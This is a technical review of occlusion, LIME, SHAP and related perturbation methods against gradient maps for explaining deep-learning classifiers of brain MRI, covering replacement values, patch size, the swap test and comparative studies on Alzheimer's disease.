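# SHAP, LIME and occlusion as alternatives to gradient maps for explaining deep learning on brain images

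## Brain scans, classifiers and attribution maps

Deep neural networks can diagnose conditions such as Alzheimer's disease or a tumour from a brain scan, or estimate the person's age. The output is a label or a number and doesn't show which parts of the scan produced it. Researchers and physicians who want to know this have to compute it separately, usually as a coloured overlay on the scan with high scores in the regions that strongly influenced the output.

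Most of these overlays are gradient maps, which software computes by working backwards through the network from the output to the scan, using derivatives or related rules. Perturbation methods instead alter parts of the scan, run the network again and record the change in output. Occlusion replaces one patch or region at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many partly masked copies of the scan. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates each part's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts, and some versions also use backward passes. The evidence for the two families is uneven. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test in which the correct anatomical answer was known, on about 45,000 scans, but did not include occlusion,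 LIME or SHAP.

### From the scanner to the classifier

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records the inside of the head as a three-dimensional grid of voxels, small cubes typically about a millimetre on each side that each hold one intensity value. Structural MRI shows anatomy, and functional MRI tracks brain activity over time. On T1-weighted scans, the structural type most common in dementia research, white matter appears bright, grey matter darker, and the fluid-filled ventricles in the middle of the brain nearly black.

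Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls on MRI scans. They took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 controls from a large research archive, matched the groups by age and sex, and put nobody in both the training and test sets. They cropped each scan to 160 × 240 × 256 voxels (about 9.8 million) and corrected the slow drifts in brightness that scanners introduce. They then registered it, warping it onto a standard template so that the same position means roughly the same anatomy in everyone, and scaled its intensities to a common reference, the white-matter peak. For half of their experiments they also removed the skull, using a program that outlines the brain and blanks everything outside it.

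Registration also makes it possible to divide a scan into named regions, using an atlas (a set of structures outlined on a standard brain). *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) registered brain scans to an atlas of 95 regions and applied the same transformation to the attribution maps. This reduces millions of voxel scores to 95 regional scores, with names that a neurologist recognises. The regions expected to matter in Alzheimer's disease are fairly well established. *APLG-Net*, a 2026 paper on classifying the disease from MRI, lists the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex, amygdala, medial temporal lobe and ventricles. In Alzheimer's, the hippocampus shrinks and the ventricles enlarge.

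Older classifiers used hand-made measurements of these structures, such as the volume of the hippocampus, whereas a three-dimensional convolutional network works directly on the voxels. It applies filters, which in Tinauer and colleagues' network are blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. Each filter slides over the volume, and at every position the network multiplies the 27 intensities by the 27 weights and adds up the results. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative sums to zero. The result is a new volume, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the weights. Each convolutional layer has eight filters, and every second layer moves its filters two steps at a time, which halves the grid along each side. Four halvings leave 10 × 15 × 16 positions with eight values at each, or 19,200 numbers. Two final layers combine these into one output for each class, and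 the softmax function turns the two outputs into probabilities. The whole network has about 0.3 million weights. A published design with 42 million had overfitted the 1,980 scans, so the group reduced its size until the overfitting stopped.

Removing the skull raised mean accuracy from 71 to 82 per cent. Tinauer and colleagues then converted every scan to pure black and white at a chosen threshold, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained the networks again. With the skull removed, accuracy stayed between 78 and 82 per cent, even at the lowest threshold, where little more than the silhouette of the brain remains. With the skull left in, accuracy at the lowest threshold was 63 per cent. They concluded that the networks relied on the brain outline created by skull removal, an unintended shortcut. The outline cannot be the only usable cue, since networks trained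 at the highest threshold reached 78 per cent with the skull in place. It also carries some real information about shrinkage. Part of the evidence for the shortcut comes from attribution maps, in which most of the score fell at the edge of the tissue, and that part depends on the maps being reliable.

### What an attribution map is

A scan can be written as a list of N voxel intensities, x = (x₁, …, x_N), and the output of interest, here the score for Alzheimer's disease, as f(x). An attribution method gives every voxel a number R_i, its contribution to f(x). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution map as these numbers arranged in the shape of the input. Positive values mark voxels that raise the output and negative values mark voxels that lower it, although several methods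 discard the sign. The same definitions apply when the network predicts age, with f(x) as the predicted age. "Saliency map" and "heatmap" usually mean the same thing as "attribution map", the term Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) chose in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* to avoid confusion.

An attribution map is specific to one scan and one output, whereas the weights of a linear model are the same for everybody, as McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*. In a deep network, the effect of one voxel can depend on the values of others, so two patients with the same diagnosis can have different maps. Group maps are averages, and their appearance can also depend on a choice of cut-off. Tinauer and colleagues, for example, averaged the maps of their registered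 test scans and displayed only the voxels that made up the top 40 per cent of the total score.

### The gradient maps

One forward pass computes the output from the scan. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the voxels. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. Much of the appeal of gradient maps is that one pass in each direction scores all 9.8 million voxels at once.

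The plain gradient, R_i = ∂f/∂x_i, is the change in output per unit change in voxel i, with all other voxels fixed. Many programs report its absolute value, which doesn't show whether a voxel counts for or against the diagnosis. The maps tend to look speckled because voxels of similar intensity can have very different derivatives, a problem that Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, call shattered gradients.

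SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in gradient maps by adding random noise to n copies of the scan, computing the gradient for each copy and averaging the results. This takes n backward passes instead of one, and the user has to choose both n and the strength of the noise. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) warn in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that the averaging can also blur sharp local features.

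Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the voxel's own intensity, R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. A voxel with intensity zero therefore scores zero whatever its derivative, as in the blank background of a skull-stripped scan. Bright tissue also gets a stronger score than dark tissue with the same derivative. The ventricles are dark on T1-weighted scans, so this weakens their scores, even though their enlargement is one of the signs of Alzheimer's disease.

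At each ReLU, an ordinary backward pass blocks the derivative if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks the derivative if it is itself negative. The resulting maps are sharper, but Munroe and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the maps did not depend on the weights of the network's higher layers or on the labels in its training data. Such maps cannot explain much about a particular classifier.

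Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the feature maps A₁, …, A_K of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It has three steps:

1. For each feature map, average the derivative of f over all positions. This gives a weight α_k.
2. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: ReLU(Σ α_k A_k).
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the scan.

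The third step makes the maps coarse. In a network like that of Tinauer and colleagues, the last layer has 2,400 positions, and each would cover a block of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels. Siegel and colleagues note that small lesions and subtle changes in shape can disappear at that resolution.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the model's output, f(x), as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backward through the network to the input voxels. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions (activation times connecting weight). A unit with relevance 4 whose two inputs contributed 6 and 2 passes back 3 and 1. Under the basic rule, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the voxel scores add up to the output. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so practitioners use modified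 rules. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. Tinauer and colleagues chose a variant that passes relevance back only through positive contributions.

Some of these methods can be equivalent despite their different names. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the ε-rule reduces to input times gradient in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. Most brain-imaging work uses other LRP rules, for which the equivalence does not hold.

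### A tiny change and a removal

People who ask which parts of a scan mattered may want to know how the output responds to a tiny change in a voxel, or how it responds when that part of the scan is removed. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear forecast of a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro in the second investment raises the forecast far more. But if the person holds 10,000 euros of the first and 100 of the second, removing the first lowers the forecast by 10,500 euros and removing the second lowers it by 1,000. The second investment ranks higher by derivative and the first by removal, and both rankings are correct.

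In a linear model, multiplying the derivative by the change in the input gives the change in the output. In a neural network the slope changes with the input, so this shortcut can fail badly. A two-class softmax is equivalent to a sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), applied to the difference s between the two class outputs. If a patient has s = 6, the probability of Alzheimer's disease is 0.9975. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is p(1 − p), or 0.0025. Every voxel's gradient is multiplied by this factor, so a small change anywhere in the scan barely moves the probability. Now suppose the left hippocampus contributes 5 of the 6 points. If it is replaced with something that contributes nothing, s falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Multiplying the 5 points by the slope would have predicted a drop of 0.012, but the actual drop is 0.27, more than twenty times as large.

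Researchers call this saturation. The gradient is the slope at 6, where the curve is nearly flat, while the effect of removal depends on the average slope between 6 and 1. That average is about 0.053, and multiplying it by the distance of 5 gives the 0.27.

An easy partial remedy is to explain the score s instead of the probability. Rahman and colleagues define their maps on the score for this kind of output, and in the example its slope with respect to the region's contribution is 1 everywhere. This fixes only the last step, and flat stretches can also occur inside the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and is flat by the time it reaches the actual input. The gradient there is zero, although the input accounts for the entire rise. The same paper introduced integrated gradients, which average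 the gradient at points along a straight line from a baseline image, often all zeros, to the real scan, then multiply the average by the difference between the two. The resulting values add up to the difference in output between scan and baseline, but the method requires many backward passes and a choice of baseline.

Removal has its own saturation problem. Suppose the score is −4, plus 5 points from the left hippocampus and 5 from the right, so that it is again 6. Removing either one alone lowers the probability from 0.9975 to 0.73, while removing both lowers it to 0.02. The two separate drops of 0.27 give little indication that removing the pair lowers the probability by 0.98. Rahman and colleagues make the same criticism of occlusion, which hides one region at a time and can therefore underestimate features that substitute for each other.

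### How often brain researchers use each method

Siegel and colleagues counted how often explanation methods were used on brain images in two reviews of medical imaging, published in 2022 and 2023. Rahman and colleagues surveyed about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025 and listed the publications under each method.

| Method | 2022 review, counted by Siegel and colleagues | 2023 review, counted by Siegel and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
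|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and close relatives | 23 | 9 | 160 |
| LRP | 5 | 3 | 58 |
| SHAP | not listed | 2 | 52 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 1 | 39 |
| Integrated gradients | not listed | not listed | 35 |
| LIME | not listed | 2 | 21 |
| Plain gradient | 3 (as "backpropagation") | not listed | 18 |
| DeepLIFT (a backward method that compares the scan with a reference) | not listed | not listed | 13 |
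| SmoothGrad | not listed | 1 | 8 |

Grad-CAM is the most used method in every count. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP together make up 2 of the 42 uses in the first review, 5 of 22 in the second and 123 of 454 in the 2026 survey. Some of that growth may come from scope and counting, because the survey also covers electroencephalography, positron emission tomography and functional MRI, and a study that compared several methods counts once under each.

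The figure of 52 uses for SHAP needs the most care, because many of them explain graph networks or conventional models with a modest number of input variables, such as the thickness of each cortical region, and don't produce maps over the voxels of a scan. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) shows this pattern within a single project, using Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, for the three-dimensional scans and SHAP for the table of clinical data.

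The gap is narrower in a stricter selection by Munroe and colleagues, who included only peer-reviewed studies of neural networks and excluded electroencephalography, leaving 75 papers. They list 14 under perturbation methods, which they take to include LIME, 15 under class activation maps such as Grad-CAM, 8 under gradient methods and 4 under other backward methods. Some papers appear in more than one group.

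These numbers don't measure quality. Rahman and colleagues found that researchers often picked a method arbitrarily or by rule of thumb, and they attribute much of the popularity of such methods to free software and ease of use. As an example, they contrast Grad-CAM, which was used 160 times despite serious limitations, with integrated gradients, which has a stronger theoretical basis but was used 35 times.

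## What it means to remove part of a brain scan

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all need the network's output for a scan with part of it missing. A convolutional network can't run on a scan with a gap, because its filters need a number at every voxel. "Removing" the left hippocampus therefore means overwriting its voxels with values that the researcher has to choose.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that three choices define each of 26 explanation methods: how the method removes parts of the input, which output it studies, and how it turns changes in that output into scores. In their classification, occlusion replaces the removed part with zeros, LIME for images replaces it with default values, and SHAP averages over values from a data distribution. The choices are independent, so any of these methods can use any replacement, and a bad replacement can make the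 scores from all of them misleading.

### Replacement values

Let S be the set of voxels to remove and r an image of the same size that supplies the replacement. The altered scan keeps the original intensity x_i at every voxel outside S and takes r_i at every voxel inside it. The occlusion score of S is f(x) minus the output for the altered scan. The common choices of r are:

- Zero: r_i = 0 for every voxel.
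- Population mean: r_i is the average intensity at position i over many registered scans. Some researchers use one average for the whole brain.
- Blur: r_i is a weighted average of the intensities around voxel i, with weights that fall off with distance.
- Noise: r_i is a random number, for example any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability.
- Generated tissue: a second network produces r, usually from the scan itself, so that it resembles plausible anatomy.
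- Reference patch: r_i is the intensity at position i in another person's registered scan.

Setting a region to zero is the simplest way to remove it, but also the easiest to misread, because the meaning of zero depends on the preprocessing. Zero is black if the preprocessing scales intensities from 0 to 1, and medium grey if it subtracts the mean intensity. Blurring a region erases fine texture, but an enlarged ventricle that is wider than the blur stays dark, so much of the evidence for Alzheimer's disease could remain. A population mean is smoother than any real brain, since everyone's cortex folds differently.

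Computed tomography (CT) has a more natural replacement value because its intensities follow a fixed physical scale. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses −1024, the value of air on that scale, but acknowledges that even this may create images unlike the training data. MRI has no such scale, and the same tissue in the same person can have different intensities in two scans from the same machine (Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues, *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, 2020).

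### A black patch in a healthy brain

Fluid, which is nearly black on T1-weighted scans, fills the space that shrinking tissue leaves behind, so a black patch can look like disease.

Suppose a classifier detects Alzheimer's disease using only one small region beside the ventricles, with intensities scaled so that black is 0, fluid is 0.1 and grey matter is 0.5. The region contains grey matter in healthy people but fluid in patients, because the ventricle has expanded into it. The classifier computes a score s = 3 − 10·I, where I is the region's average intensity, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability of disease. The score is −2 for a healthy person, which gives a probability of 0.12, and 2 for a patient, which gives 0.88.

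| Replacement for the region | Intensity | Probability afterwards | Change for the patient | Change for the healthy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.95 | +0.07 | +0.83 |
| Mean of equal numbers of patients and healthy people | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Healthy tissue | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 0 |
| Patient's tissue | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0 | +0.76 |

Covering healthy tissue with zeros raises the probability of disease from 0.12 to 0.95. The result for the patient is just as misleading. The diagnosis depends entirely on this region, but covering it with zeros slightly raises the probability of disease, so a map would show the region as weak evidence against disease. The patient's region gets the large score it should have only when it is replaced with healthy tissue.

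Real networks combine many regions, so the effect will usually be less extreme. Nigri and colleagues give the same argument for distrusting occlusion in Alzheimer's disease, and Rieke and colleagues suspected such an artefact in their own occlusion maps. An alternative is to restore tissue instead of removing it, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues did with grey matter in patients' scans.

### Inputs unlike the training data

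A replacement can distort the result even if it doesn't resemble disease. A black cube in the white matter has flat faces and sharp corners, which no brain contains. Convolutional filters respond strongly to edges, and the network's training didn't determine how it should respond to edges like these. A change in the output may therefore come from the loss of useful information about the tissue or from the cube itself. Munroe and colleagues list this ambiguity as a disadvantage of perturbation methods in general. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that most brain-imaging researchers who use these methods don't train their networks on altered scans.

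One solution is to use a transformer, which reads an image as a collection of patches, so the user can leave some out instead of painting over them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the bias that blacked-out pixels introduce and showed that transformers allow this more natural kind of removal. That doesn't help anyone who needs to explain an existing convolutional network. Covert and colleagues also list methods that train a separate model for every subset of the input. With only ten brain regions this would take 1,024 models, and the result would describe all of them together rather than the one network in clinical use.

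An easier safeguard is to check whether replacing healthy tissue changes the network's output, since it shouldn't. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020) describes such a check on mammograms, using a network that paints in plausible healthy tissue. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.89 on the original images. It stayed at 0.89 when the painted patches covered healthy tissue and fell to 0.86 when they covered disease. On chest X-rays, painting over healthy tissue lowered it only from 0.89 to 0.88. A replacement that failed this check would be hard to defend, but passing can't rule out a large disturbance in one patient, because these figures are averages over many images.

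### The swap test

Nigri and colleagues designed the swap test to keep the altered images close to real brains. It works on registered scans, in four steps:

1. The network classifies the scan to be explained. If it predicts Alzheimer's disease, the user picks a random reference scan from healthy people whom the network classified correctly. If it predicts a healthy brain, the reference comes from correctly classified patients.
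2. The user copies a cube from the explained scan into the same position in the reference scan.
3. The network runs on the altered reference, and the change in its probability of Alzheimer's disease becomes the score for that position.
4. The user repeats this for every cube and for several references, then averages the maps.

The test copies a patch from the explained scan into the reference, so it measures how a piece of the patient's brain changes the network's output for an otherwise healthy one. This matters when regions can substitute for each other. In the earlier example with two hippocampi, removing one lowered the probability by only 0.27, but inserting one diseased hippocampus into a healthy brain raises it from 0.02 to 0.73. Insertion can also show less than removal. If the starting score were −9 instead of −4, the network would need both sides to diagnose disease, and inserting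 one would barely change the probability.

Nigri and colleagues used scans from 826 healthy people and 422 patients in two research archives, and cropped each scan to a central block of 100 × 100 × 100 voxels. They trained four networks and compared the swap test with occlusion by a fixed value, using cubes 20 voxels wide, five references per scan and 50 random images, and scored the maps in two ways.

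To test continuity, they altered each scan slightly and measured how much its map changed. Swap-test maps changed by 15.5 to 17.4 and occlusion maps by 24.9 to 41.9, while the average distance between the maps of different scans was 30.6. For both fully three-dimensional networks, slightly altering a scan changed its occlusion map by more than that average distance.

To test selectivity, they made a reversed map by keeping one cube and replacing everything else, then correlated it with the ordinary map. They expected a good method to give a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.36 to −0.64 for the swap test and −0.06 to +0.22 for occlusion. However, the comparison is biased towards the swap test because a cube 20 voxels wide fills only 0.8 per cent of the volume. The reversed occlusion test therefore gives the network an image that is more than 99 per cent blank, while the reversed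 swap test gives it a nearly complete brain.

In one example patient, the swap test highlighted the hippocampus, while occlusion highlighted an area outside the brain, which is hard to explain except as a reaction to the patch. But neither score compares the maps with a known correct answer, and the study used only one kind of occlusion, so the results don't show how a better replacement value would have performed.

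The swap test also has drawbacks. Nigri and colleagues registered their scans with rotation, scaling and shearing only, which can't line up individual folds of the cortex, so a copied cube will often have visible seams. They also drew references at random within the diagnostic group, so if the reference person is ten years younger, part of the change in output may reflect age.

### A healthy version of the same scan

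Replacing tissue with a disease-free version of the patient's own tissue would avoid mismatches between people. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, using integrated gradients, a gradient map whose baseline image has the same role as a replacement value. They argue that a medical baseline should meet three conditions, which they call semantic missingness: the network detects almost no evidence of the disease in it, it looks like a plausible scan, and it stays close to the scan being explained.

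Two methods produced such baselines. The first compresses the scan into a short code with a variational autoencoder, a network that can also turn codes back into images, and adjusts the code until the classifier is 99 per cent confident that the image is healthy. The second adds noise to the scan, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise while steering the result towards healthy images. Only the first method uses the classifier that the map is supposed to explain.

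The brain MRI test used 277 images with outlined tumours. The table gives relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the tumour outline, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when tumour pixels rank above the rest.

| Baseline | Share of score inside the tumour | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black) | 0.35 | 0.39 |
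| Ones (white) | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Blur | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Uniform noise | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mean of healthy scans | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| One random healthy scan | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Average over 50 healthy scans used one by one | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Healthy version from the diffusion model | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Healthy version from the autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The generated versions worked best, but only slightly better than plain black, and about 60 per cent of the score still fell outside the tumour. Black did better than scans of real healthy people, probably because integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by the difference between scan and baseline. Tumours in this dataset are mostly bright, so they differ strongly from black and little from white, while another person's brain differs from the patient's almost everywhere. In Alzheimer's disease the important change is often dark fluid, which differs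 little from black, so a black baseline would be a poor choice there, as white was here.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that if the healthy version differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all of the score falls on those pixels, because the difference is zero everywhere else. But if a network relied on a shortcut outside the tumour, such as a scanner artefact, and the healthy version left the artefact in place, the artefact would score zero. The map would then match the tumour outline without revealing the shortcut. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the change in the prediction depends only on the diseased pixels. The figures in the table measure agreement with an outline, which is a test of plausibility, so they can't show whether such shortcuts existed.

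The quality of generated tissue is improving. *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (2023) introduced a competition to fill lesions with synthetic healthy tissue, mainly so that software for healthy brains could process patients' scans. *Now You Have My Healthy Attention* (2026) reports a structural similarity of 0.864 on 219 validation cases (1 is a perfect match to the real tissue), although the output is still somewhat too smooth. Its network uses the patient's opposite hemisphere as a template. This works better for a tumour on one side than for Alzheimer's disease, which usually damages both sides.

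### Cubes, supervoxels and atlas regions

The user also has to decide how much to remove at once. Changing a single voxel rarely affects the output, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that removing a very large patch no longer gives local information.

Covering cubes of a scan requires no anatomical knowledge, but it relies on the relevant pattern fitting inside one cube. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, examined an earlier method that covers a block of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels around each position. Such a block can be half cortex and half white matter, which makes it impossible to tell which tissue caused the change in the model's output. They also found that the method's maps were irregular and did not identify the regions that matter for diagnosis. Nigri and colleagues chose 20 voxels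 as a compromise because smaller cubes gave finer but noisier maps.

Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar intensity, and supervoxels are their three-dimensional equivalent. Using either assumes that the network's evidence follows visible boundaries. A superpixel covers only one slice, so removing it leaves the rest of the structure intact in the slices above and below. Yang and colleagues used supervoxels at up to 20 levels, from large areas such as the whole white matter down to small fragments, and averaged each voxel's scores over the levels. The lateral ventricles stood out clearly, but the cortex did not, because the software split this thin, spread-out sheet into many pieces and removing one left the others to support the diagnosis. Class activation maps, which don't involve removing anything, did highlight most of the cortex.

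Using atlas regions assumes that registration is accurate and that the network's evidence follows anatomical borders. With simple registration, the atlas outline of a shrunken hippocampus may also include the fluid around it, so removing the region removes both. The shortcut that Tinauer and colleagues found, the outline of the skull-stripped brain, doesn't belong to any one region, so a regional map would spread its importance thinly across much of the cortex. This pattern could be mistaken for widespread atrophy.

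For networks that label every voxel, *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) divides the scan into either equal cubes or the regions in the network's own prediction. Using the predicted regions avoids drawing outlines by hand, but any mistakes in the prediction carry over.

### Relevant compared with what?

A score for the hippocampus always depends on what replaced it, and the map doesn't show what that was. Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *3D ReX* with a network that distinguished 655 stroke patients from 581 healthy people. Their method searches for a small part of the scan that is enough to preserve the diagnosis when replacement values fill the rest. It found areas that overlapped the stroke lesion when the replacement values were zeros, a different part of the brain when they came from a healthy scan, and nothing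 interpretable when they were the mean intensity of stroke patients.

The paper suggests that the healthy-tissue result may show that the network's decision depends on a more complex set of regions. Another possibility is that, because the patients and controls came from different archives, the network learned differences between the archives as well as signs of stroke. The paper shows only individual examples, with no numerical evaluation, so it doesn't provide enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

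*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that maps should differ when the baseline changes, because different baselines answer different questions. This answers the objection that a map which changes with an arbitrary setting can't explain the network. On this view, a researcher goes wrong only by failing to state the baseline or by presenting the map as the only correct one. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that model physical systems, also recommends reporting the baseline with every map.

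This reply is convincing as long as somebody deliberately chooses replacement tissue that fits the clinical question, and it is hard to think of a question that a black cube would fit. To learn why the network called a patient ill, a doctor needs healthy tissue from someone of similar age. To learn why it chose Alzheimer's disease over frontotemporal dementia, tissue from a patient with frontotemporal dementia is better. For a question about progression, the replacement could come from the patient's own earlier scan.

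Covert and colleagues argue for filling the missing region with tissue that is likely given the rest of the scan and averaging the network's output over the possibilities. They show that no other approach is consistent with the standard rules of probability. The resulting score measures what a region adds to the rest of the scan. If a patient's whole brain has shrunk, the likely replacement is also shrunken tissue, so the output barely changes and the region scores near zero, even if the network relies on it heavily.

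## Occlusion maps and learned masks

An occlusion map repeats one removal at many places in the scan. For a patch p, the score is

s_p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced).

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the intact scan and store the output f(x).
2. Place the patch in a corner of the scan, overwrite the voxels under it with the replacement values and run the network again.
3. Subtract the new output from f(x). A positive score means that the tissue under the patch supported the output, and a negative score means that it counted against it.
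4. Move the patch by a fixed number of voxels, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole volume.
5. Give each voxel the average score of all the patches that covered it.

If the stride equals the patch width, each voxel lies under only one patch, so there is nothing to average. With a smaller stride, the patches overlap. *SliceMap*, a 2026 paper that looks for sex differences in single slices of brain scans, moved a 15 × 15 pixel window five pixels at a time, so nine windows covered each inner pixel.

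### Patch size and stride

Averaging over overlapping patches smooths the map but also spreads the score beyond the tissue responsible for it. Suppose the output drops by 0.6 whenever a patch 20 voxels wide covers one critical voxel, and otherwise stays the same. Along one axis, with a stride of 1, 20 patch positions cover any given voxel. If that voxel lies d voxels from the critical one, 20 − d of those positions cover both, so its average score is 0.6 × (1 − d/20). The map therefore shows a blob 39 voxels wide, with a score of 0.6 at the critical voxel, 0.3 ten voxels away and zero from 20 voxels on. With a stride of 20, the map would show a uniform block 20 voxels wide, and the critical voxel could be anywhere inside it.

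Some studies interpolate instead of averaging. *Enhancing Brain Age Prediction and Neurodegeneration Detection with Contrastive Learning*, a 2025 paper that estimates age from the mechanical properties of brain tissue, set blocks of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels to zero at 2,197 positions, then interpolated the grid of scores to the full 91 × 109 × 91 voxels. The resulting map has a value for every voxel but only one measurement for about every 410 voxels.

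The same paper scored each block by how much covering it raised the mean error of the age estimates for a group of people, which differs from s_p. If the network estimates 70 for someone aged 72, and covering a region moves the estimate to 74, the output changes by four years but the size of the error stays at two. The paper also rescaled its final scores to between 0 and 1, so a zero marks the lowest-scoring blocks in the map, which may still have an effect.

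Patch size is a compromise, as Nigri and colleagues found with their cubes. Munroe and colleagues mention an Alzheimer's study whose occlusion map was unreadable because the window was too large. There is no agreed size. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, 2026) used blocks of only 3 × 3 × 3 voxels and averaged the maps of 100 people, whereas an influential early study used cubes 40 voxels wide.

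### Occlusion and gradients on the same classifier

In an early study, *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) used 969 T1-weighted scans from 344 people, 193 with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy. They registered the scans to a template with 1 mm voxels, removed the skull, and trained a network with four convolutional layers. Its accuracy was 0.77 ± 0.06 over five splits of the data, each of which kept all of a person's scans on the same side.

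They then mapped 30 patients and 30 healthy people from the test set using the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, occlusion with a 40 × 40 × 40 cube of zeros, and occlusion of one atlas region at a time. They discarded the sign of both gradient maps. For each method, they summed the scores in each atlas region and divided by the total for the brain. The table gives the four highest-scoring regions for the patients.

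| Rank | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Occlusion by cube | Occlusion by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle temporal, 6.1% | Middle temporal, 7.0% | Middle temporal, 12.1% | Middle temporal, 29.7% |
| 2 | Inferior temporal, 5.9% | Inferior temporal, 5.7% | Inferior temporal, 9.2% | Inferior temporal, 14.8% |
| 3 | Fusiform, 4.6% | Middle frontal, 4.2% | Fusiform, 6.2% | Superior temporal, 4.4% |
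| 4 | Part of the cerebellum, 3.8% | Fusiform, 3.9% | Parahippocampal, 5.4% | Hippocampus, 4.1% |
| Sum of the four | 20.4% | 20.8% | 32.9% | 53.0% |

All four methods rank the middle temporal region first, but its share varies almost fivefold. Rieke and colleagues also measured the distance between the average maps. The map from occlusion by region was about 11 units from each of the others, which were 4 to 6.5 units from one another. For the healthy group, the cube occlusion map was slightly closer to the plain gradient map than the guided backpropagation map was. The large difference was therefore between occlusion by region and the other three methods, rather than between perturbation methods and gradient maps.

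Large regions may get high shares partly because of how the scores are added up. If every voxel in a region carries the region's score, the region's total is that score times its number of voxels. A region with 30,000 voxels would then get six times the share of one with 5,000, even if covering either one lowered the probability by 0.1. *An Explainable MRI-Conditioned Generative Framework for Gene-Feature Representations in Alzheimer's Disease*, published in 2026, avoids this by giving each of its 110 regions a single number, the fall in the classifier's AUC after covering that region in every scan. Large regions still have an advantage, since covering them removes more tissue. *APOEFormer*, also from 2026, predicts from brain images whether a person carries a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. It therefore places a mask of fixed size at 100 random positions inside each region and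 averages the change. This has the opposite weakness, because a fixed mask covers a smaller fraction of a large region and leaves more of it to support the output.

The middle temporal share in the cube maps also differed between the groups, at 12.1 per cent for patients and 6.2 per cent for healthy people, while the plain gradient gave 6.1 per cent for both. Rieke and colleagues suspected that the network responded to the patch as if it were atrophy. This is plausible even though the patch wasn't black, because they had scaled every voxel to a mean of zero over the training scans. A patch of zeros therefore amounts to the average of patients and healthy people, which is somewhat shrunken compared with healthy tissue.

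Rieke and colleagues say occlusion maps are more concentrated because a patch covers only a small part of a widespread pattern. The supervoxel maps of Yang and colleagues have the same limitation. Rieke and colleagues therefore recommend gradient maps when relevance is probably spread across the image.

This argument works only if the uncovered tissue makes up for the covered tissue. In a model that adds small contributions from a hundred places, covering one place removes only that contribution, and the occlusion map is as spread out as the evidence. The gradient maps could also look spread out because Rieke and colleagues discarded the sign, so the speckle in the gradients can't cancel when they add up a region, and every region gets some score. They had no ground truth, so the study can't show which kind of map was closer to what the network used. Other comparisons have had mixed results.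 Munroe and colleagues cite one Alzheimer's study in which plain gradients and occlusion agreed and another, on diffusion MRI, in which the gradients highlighted relevant regions and occlusion did not.

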